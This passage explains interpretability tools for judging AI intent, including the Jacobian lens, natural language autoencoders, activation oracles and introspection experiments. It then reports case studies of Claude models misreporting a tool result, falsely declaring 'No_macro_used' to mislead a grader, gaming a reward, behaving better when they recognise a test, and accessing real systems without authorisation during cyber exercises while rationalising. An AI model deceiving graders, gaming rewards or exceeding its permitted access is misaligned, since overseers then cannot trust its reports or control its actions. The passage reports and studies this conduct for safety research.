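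Suppose someone slightly changes the activation *h* at one layer and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual vector at that position and at later ones. For a small change, the effect is roughly proportional to its size, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry of the matrix gives the change in one number of the final vector for each unit of change in one number of *h*. The researchers computed Jacobians on a thousand prompts and averaged them over the prompts, the positions *t* and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

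*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)

This gives one fixed matrix for each layer. To read an activation from that layer, an investigator computes

readout = softmax(*W_U* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where *W_U* is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the investigator reads the top of the list.

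In the two-word model, leaving out the rescaling, the score for "Sure" is the activation's first coordinate and the score for "Sorry" is its second. Suppose a middle layer has the activation *h* = (3, 0), and the later layers usually swap the two coordinates. Then *J* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and *J* · *h* is (0, 3). The logit lens gives "Sure" a score of 3, while the J-lens gives a score of 3 to "Sorry", the word the model would usually output.

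The Jacobian is averaged over many prompts because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what the activation generally disposes the model to say with what the model is doing with it on that occasion. If our agent represents a violation while it chooses a file, the main effect on that prompt might be to make "audit" more likely. Across a thousand other prompts, the same representation would mostly make "violation" more likely. The readout therefore lists words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, emphasise that the model is ready to report these concepts if asked, but may never do so.

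### What happens without those words

The J-lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. The *J-space* is the set of activations made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

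That small part has a large effect on reasoning. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the readout at middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" coordinates, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

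The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, which these swaps don't show. They found a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

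They then suppressed the J-space more generally. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

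### How to read a readout

A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been in the readout during all three tasks. If "hide" appears just before our agent deletes the log, the investigator still has to test whether the deletion depends on that word.

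Some computations leave no trace in the readout. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths must keep track of how many characters it has written, but no numbers appear in the readout unless someone asks for the count. An agent that had covered up violations often enough in training might do it just as automatically. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens could miss a well-practised misaligned behaviour.

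Forbidding something can also put it into the readout. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared more often than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they told the models to think about it. So a company rule against deleting audit.log could be enough to put "delete" in the readout. And because the readout is a flat list, "hide", "violation" and "log" would fit both an agent that plans to hide a violation and one that is worried about somebody else hiding it. Chalmers describes the same problem with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

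Several related words may amount to one piece of evidence. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but after Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across all layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache therefore think the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas. If "hide", "conceal" and "secret" all appear at one token, the investigator shouldn't count them as three findings.

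The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. In the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers don't yet contain anything that can be put into words. In the last few layers, the readout is just the next token. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense. But the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it is practical to run it over every token of a long transcript.

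### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can't express "the user is probably Russian, although they write in English". For that, an investigator needs sentences. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to turn a planned "rabbit" into a "mouse" produces them. It is a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, and consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under study:

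1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description, and tries to produce the original activation from it.

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor will miss by more. Training therefore minimises

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. The researchers report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that distance is 1 and the loss is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time would score 0.

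Copies of the model can't do this without further training, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. To prepare both models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. This raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

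The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code, in which the choice or order of words carried information that no human reader would notice. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

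NLAs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

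### Invented details and recurring themes

Verbalizers produce some false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check many of the verbalizers' claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

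Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. This makes sense because the verbalizer describes each activation separately and picks its words partly at random, so it is unlikely to produce the same false detail twice, while a theme present in ten activations should recur. But recurrence doesn't protect against a consistent bias. If a verbalizer tends to mention concealment whenever an agent deletes something, it will do so at every token around the deletion. An investigator can check for this by also running it on some innocent deletions.

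All these checks concern claims that anyone can verify by reading the text. Claims about what the model wants can't be verified that way, so the best check is to change its activations and see how its behaviour changes. The change from "rabbit" to "mouse" was only moderately convincing, since a vector made from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might simply promote the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt promised Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took the description of one token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention them. However, small changes to the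 prompt could also alter the original behaviour.

An NLA also takes a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for the reinforcement learning alone. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. An investigator with a long agent transcript could run the J-lens over all of it and use the NLA only on the stretches that look interesting.

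### Activation oracles

An investigator who already suspects concealment can ask about it directly using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic published Karvonen and colleagues' account of the method in December 2025. The user writes a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens, adds the activations to the oracle's residual stream at those positions, and types a question.

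The oracle learns from three kinds of exercise. In the first, the model under study has an instruction such as "act like a pirate", and the oracle answers questions about how the model will behave. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts the words before or after the token that the activation came from. The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like.

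In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers gave the oracle the model's activations at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracle could still uncover the word, even though it had trained only on the version of the model from before it learned the game. On three of four tasks that required finding something fine-tuning had added to a model, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method.

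One disadvantage of oracles is that the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question could raise or lower scores by 10%. When asked about a model's reply to a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up theory about memorable brand names. An NLA's unprompted mention of concealment is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Is the agent hiding something?" An oracle also gives no information about things it isn't asked about.

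A subtler problem is that an oracle may draw conclusions that the model hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the same clues and report it as the model's belief. Reports of intent are especially prone to this error. Our agent might represent the violation, the file and the full disk without any plan that connects them, and the oracle might report a motive that the agent didn't have.

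### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, investigated this worry through a series of experiments. They call information *privileged* if you can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a describer on questions and answers, much like an activation oracle.

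The simplest control leaves out the activations and gives the describer only the original text and the question. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time this way. LIT and Patchscopes, which do use the activations, scored 64% and 38%. Earlier work had used high scores on these questions as evidence for the methods, but such scores don't show that the describer got any information from the activations.

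Another control tests whether the describer could simply be recovering the prompt. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT on most of the question sets when it was given activations from every token.

Li and colleagues then tested the methods when the two models knew different things. They taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, but didn't teach them to the describer. When the facts fitted what one might guess from a person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, that fell to 3%. The describer's answers then matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was giving its own guesses about the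 names. When the countries, foods and so on were invented too, both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse experiment, the describer knew about the invented people and the target didn't. LIT still gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, though none of that knowledge could have come from the target. The zeros could also mean that the activations didn't contain the answers at the layers tested, but that can't explain the reverse result.

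Li and colleagues suggest a better test. Researchers find inputs that the target and the describer would answer differently, give the describer the target's activations, and check whether its answer changes to match the target's.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the J-lens, because it has no second model that could add facts. Its readout could still repeat the prompt, but "spider" wasn't in the prompt, and swapping it changed the answer. The secret-word experiment with activation oracles comes fairly close to the test that Li and colleagues propose, since the oracle's training had never connected that word with the game. The experiment would be weaker evidence if the conversation already contained hints that might let any reader guess the word.

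The evidence for NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer has less to infer from than a reader of the whole text, because it sees only one activation. But it starts as a copy of the target model and so shares the target's knowledge, even in their audit of a deliberately misaligned test model. They also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their numerical tests, so those tests can't show whether the verbalizer is reading the activation or inferring its explanation. The edits that changed the model's behaviour are better evidence.

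The objection is serious for the deleted log, because any reader of the agent's transcript would suspect a cover-up. A verbalizer or an oracle that had recovered the gist of the text would report one too. The investigator should first give the transcript to an ordinary language model and ask for the motive. If it also answers "concealment", the same answer from an oracle adds little evidence. A stronger test would run the same transcript through a second agent that behavioural tests have shown to protect records. Because the text is identical, only a tool that draws on the activations can describe the two agents differently.

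### Asking the model itself

It would be simplest to ask the agent why it deleted the file. The answer might be dishonest. It might also be sincere in form but have nothing to do with the computation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a self-report that does better:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
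- *Grounding*: it depends on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different description.
- *Internality*: the model doesn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it, and doesn't just blurt out the word that the state promotes.

To test for these, Lindsey puts a known state into the model by adding a vector to its activations, then asks the model about it. The vector for a word such as "dust" is the activation on "Tell me about dust" minus the average activation for other words. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and names the right concept. Otherwise the vector might simply have made the model output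 "dust".

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, it stopped responding coherently. Even in successful trials, researchers can verify only the detection and the name of the concept. The model may have made up the rest, such as how the thought felt.

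At these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of being present, and the model detects it 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a "no", the chance that the concept is present is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better, but an agent's denial that it meant to hide anything should be treated as weak evidence until somebody has measured how often it fails to detect such an intention.

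In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a report of intent should. But the experiment also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that someone else inserted.

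Gurnee and colleagues linked these reports to the J-space. When they split a concept's vector into its J-space part and the remainder, Sonnet 4.5 reported the J-space part nearly as often as a pure J-lens direction, and rarely reported the remainder. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9% when they disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens, while disabling random heads had no such effect.

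Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the responsible heads in three small open models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model which it was. The prompt's wording never changed and only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't find a clue in the text. Averaged over several ways of labelling the tokens, the models picked the right one in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection.

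About 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which token it named. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the token from the router heads' run. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads' outputs still encoded the injection's location.

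### Introspection or a sense that something is wrong?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. A model that detects an injection might be using information about its own activations, or it might only be registering that something is unusual. Lindsey's design cannot separate these explanations, because the only unusual trials are those with an injection.

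Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also often classified the new trials as injections. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated activation and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

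The same paper examines earlier studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input's token vectors predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have been predicting the labels from the text alone, which is the same objection that Li and colleagues raise in another setting.

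Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states, though they don't claim that models lack one. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Opus 4.1 had to name the injected concept as well as notice it, and a bare sense that something is wrong wouldn't supply the name. Even if Lindsey's results do show introspection in the stronger sense, they concern noticing a foreign vector that somebody has just added. An investigator needs a model to give the reason for an act that grew out of its ordinary processing, and none of these experiments tests whether it can.

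### Choosing a tool

For the deleted log, it makes sense to run the J-lens over the whole transcript first, then use an NLA on the tokens where the readout changes, and only then put specific questions to an oracle. Asking the agent to explain itself takes very little effort and may turn up a lead, but the investigator should ask in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't affect later behaviour. Any findings from these tools are hypotheses, which steering or patching can test.

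| Tool | Needs | Gives | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | The weights, and one averaged matrix per layer from about 1,000 prompts | A ranked list of single words at every token and layer, at low cost | Misses concepts without a one-token name and automatic behaviour; doesn't show how words relate; noisy in the first third of the layers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model, and about 500 generated tokens per activation | A description in sentences, without a question to prompt it | Invents details; may infer more than the activation contains; usually covers one layer |
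| Activation oracle | A trained copy of the model, and a question | An answer to that question, sometimes even about a later fine-tuned version | Follows the wording of the question; may draw conclusions the model never drew; leaves out whatever nobody asks |
| Asking the model | Only a prompt, though checking the answer requires access to activations | The model's own account | Misses most injected concepts; can confuse a strange prompt with a changed activation; may be invented or dishonest |

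## Judging whether an act was intended

The deleted log is an invented case, and the evidence in real cases is less tidy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several acts by Claude models that looked deliberate, along with readings from their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. The table lists a claim about intent for each of four of these acts and shows whether it meets the four conditions, which the researchers didn't use themselves.

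| Claim | Represented before the act | Changing that state changes the act | Adapts its means | Predicts new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result in order to deceive the user | No: deception appears only at the misreported number | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview declared its script free of macros in order to mislead a grader | Apparently | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested: one transcript |
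| Opus 4.6 gave an even number in order to earn a reward | Yes | Yes | Partly: without a reward, it gives an odd number | Weakly: the behaviour is brittle |
| Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail someone because it recognised a test | The suspicion, yes | Not shown for this act | Not tested | Not tested |

### A misreported tool result

A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also told it to report results accurately.

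From the transcript alone, this looks like a lie about the tool. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then reused that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model reused its own answer. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and when the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's number but more strongly to its own.

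An NLA that reads one layer could have missed an earlier plan. Another test would use a problem that the model can't solve without the tool. If the model then reported the tool's number faithfully, the precomputed answer would better explain the original misreport.

The timing bears only on whether the model intended to write the number. After registering the discrepancy, the model went on writing and never mentioned it. That omission is a separate act, and this time a relevant state was present beforehand. Nobody has tested whether the state influenced the omission, so the model may have left the discrepancy out on purpose.

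### A declaration for the grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA output described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

The script is suspicious even without the NLA. A false declaration in the same file as the macro is hard to explain as a slip, and anyone who read it would suspect it was meant to deceive someone. That weakens the internal evidence, because the objection by Li and colleagues applies: the verbalizer could have guessed the intent to deceive from the script.

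Two reruns with different prompts would help show whether the declaration was meant to mislead the grader. If the prompt said that the grader looks only at the script's output, a declaration aimed at the grader should disappear. If the prompt said that the grader searches the code for macros, a model that wanted to mislead the grader would have to disguise or remove the macro, while a model that added such declarations out of habit would probably leave both the macro and the declaration in place.

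### An even number for a reward

In the task where the user wanted an odd number and the system prompt rewarded even ones, Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward. When the system prompt didn't include the line about the reward, it always gave an odd number. The NLA descriptions included which numbers earned the reward, a suspicion that the task was a test of its alignment, and a choice between odd and even that it had not yet made.

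This is the only one of the four acts that the researchers changed by editing a description. Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" produced many more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. All the answers were still numbers, so the edit hadn't simply disrupted the model. The researchers built the steering vector from five descriptions of the same token and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions, so the effect is unlikely to have come from one lucky wording.

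The experiment still leaves two explanations open. The edit changed which numbers the model took to be rewarded, and the model may have responded because it seeks rewards, or because it treats the reward line as an instruction from the operator and puts the operator ahead of the user. To distinguish these, an investigator could put the line in a quoted document, where it still describes the scoring but doesn't look like an order.

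### A refusal that may depend on a suspicion

Opus 4.6 also took the blackmail test and decided not to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

If the model refused because blackmail is wrong, the refusal is good evidence about how it would behave at work. If it refused because it recognised a test, the refusal is much weaker evidence. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is in a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure the unspoken kind in four steps:

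1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. Produce an NLA description of the activation at each one.
3. Have a language model grade whether each description refers to a test, and not just to a task with the format or subject of one.
4. Count the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Even a small error rate could produce many false alarms, because the fourth step flags a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, the method would flag 78% of innocent transcripts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The test on ordinary work is therefore more informative. The method flagged two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both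 were conversations about designing evaluations.

The method can also miss awareness. If awareness shows at 5% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of those 92% of the time, but at 1% the chance falls to about 40%. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling may explain part of the gap, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the spoken suspicion took up only a small part of them. But it can't explain all of it, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the spoken suspicion didn't mention it.

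Across 16 evaluations, the measure exceeded 5% on ten. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any awareness. No one can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction when they changed something that should affect the belief:

- *Real use instead of tests.* The measure was low on ordinary traffic, including conversations flagged for harmful content, which resemble alignment tests on the surface.
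- *Steering.* They subtracted activations on a control prompt from activations on a matched prompt that announced a test. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- *Realism.* They rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were within the noise.

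The steering result is the least convincing, since an NLA should mention testing if someone has added a "testing" vector to the activation it describes. Together, the three checks support using the measure to compare evaluations. The measure isn't a probability, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

None of this shows that the suspicion caused the refusal. To test that, an investigator has to remove the suspicion and see whether the model still refuses. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In alignment evaluations, their Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations from the activations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. At least some good behaviour in tests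 therefore depends on the model recognising the test. To apply this method to a particular refusal, an investigator would also need to remove unrelated representations of similar strength for comparison, because damaging a model can also make it misbehave.

### Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents

During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems unrelated to the exercises. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it revised this judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

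The September assessment combines four kinds of evidence: the models' written reasoning, their answers to questions inserted into copies of the transcripts, reruns from edited transcripts, and readings of the models' internals. Anthropic's researchers trusted the reasoning and the answers most because they had the most experience interpreting them.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. They showed other instances of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Asking directly may explain part of the gap, but Mythos 5 leaving its judgment unstated can't explain all of it, because it had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

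Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. When asked soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world about 88% of the time, but only about 15% of the time some 180 actions later. The rate then fell to nearly zero, and rose to about 40% after the software replaced the earlier transcript with a summary. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that no operator would read the answer (27% against 13%).

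The reruns are more useful for judging intent. In one set, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the environment was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. In another set, they added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. The model then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

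These results rule out the simplest explanations. If Mythos 5 had wanted to damage real systems, it wouldn't have stopped once it knew for certain that a system was real. If it had made an honest mistake, growing doubt should have made it more cautious. Its behaviour is closest to the side effect in the audit.log case, because it pursued the exercise and gave too little weight to harm it could have foreseen. Anthropic calls this *recklessness*, and describes the way the model read evidence in favour of continuing as *biased reasoning*. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

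The internal readings address the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements about the simulation. Anthropic used NLAs and the *template lens* (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

- In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens found words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text.
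- Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of them, or 19%, NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, though the surrounding text didn't.
- In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, or 4%, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

Anthropic considers these findings weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The 19% is hard to interpret without the rate for exercises that really are simulated. "Real" is ambiguous, since a description of "a real page" may only mean that the page loaded properly. When a model argues that it may continue, "building a justification for continuing" could only be describing that text. The experiments changed the transcript, not these internal states, so they don't show whether any hidden doubt affected what the model did.

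Anthropic had a better control for an internal research model involved in another incident. It asked the model whether it would carry on if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said no but continued with its task, and the NLA's descriptions of ten of these answers repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. Its descriptions showed no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the NLA has a general bias towards describing rationalisation, but ten answers is a small number, and the two groups also differ in what the model wrote.

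This model seemed less determined to continue than Mythos 5. The researchers reran the task from around the point where its original target had gone offline, and gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. It used the command in every rerun. This would be surprising if the model wanted access to other people's systems, but it makes sense if the model had carried on because it had been given a task and saw no way to stop.

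Anthropic based its conclusions about the Opus 4.7 incident on transcripts, questions and reruns. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real reduced the rate at which the model acted against it only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note in the user's turn reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore acted on a belief about permission that it had hardly examined.

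### AISI's own investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In a passage from its first report quoted by Willison, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the people were real.

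Its later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), relied on written reasoning, direct questions and edited reruns. When a model's context fills up, the software replaces it with a summary of the work so far. The investigators edited this summary to add evidence that the person Mythos 5 was targeting was real and uninvolved, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be out of scope and would harm someone, but it continued in every run even after 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit prohibition, Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs.

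This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the model, but the position of the warning may explain the difference. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before an action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's warnings were in a summary of earlier work, and Mythos 5 could take up to 50 more turns after reading it.

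The gap between the model's answers and its actions resembles that in chat models that represent a request as harmful but still help with it. But a question can also prompt a conclusion the model hadn't reached while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer readings made during the task over questions asked afterwards. In AISI's case, such readings could help show whether Mythos 5 had disregarded the harm or never considered it. Across the models AISI tested, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model went ahead.

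Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it took a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. It gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which allowed the model to continue.

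Models do much of their training in simulated environments, so a strong expectation that people are simulated could produce the same one-sidedness without any motive. But a fixed expectation wouldn't grow during a task, and Mythos 5 called the person simulated more and more often as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change. A tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier text might explain this increase. The investigators think any motive was probably to complete the task, but they acknowledge that this is hard to analyse and that they know little about the model's training.

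### Why did newer models behave better?

Both organisations found that newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the organisations disagree on whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Anthropic's case for training, set out in September, comes from a test of biased reasoning with 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both scored 1. Opus 5 scored 5 early in its reinforcement learning and improved to 1 by the middle. Training with more alignment exercises also reduced biased reasoning on this test, which the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic thinks the added exercises may account for some of the improvement, and says it found no single root cause for Mythos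 5's behaviour.

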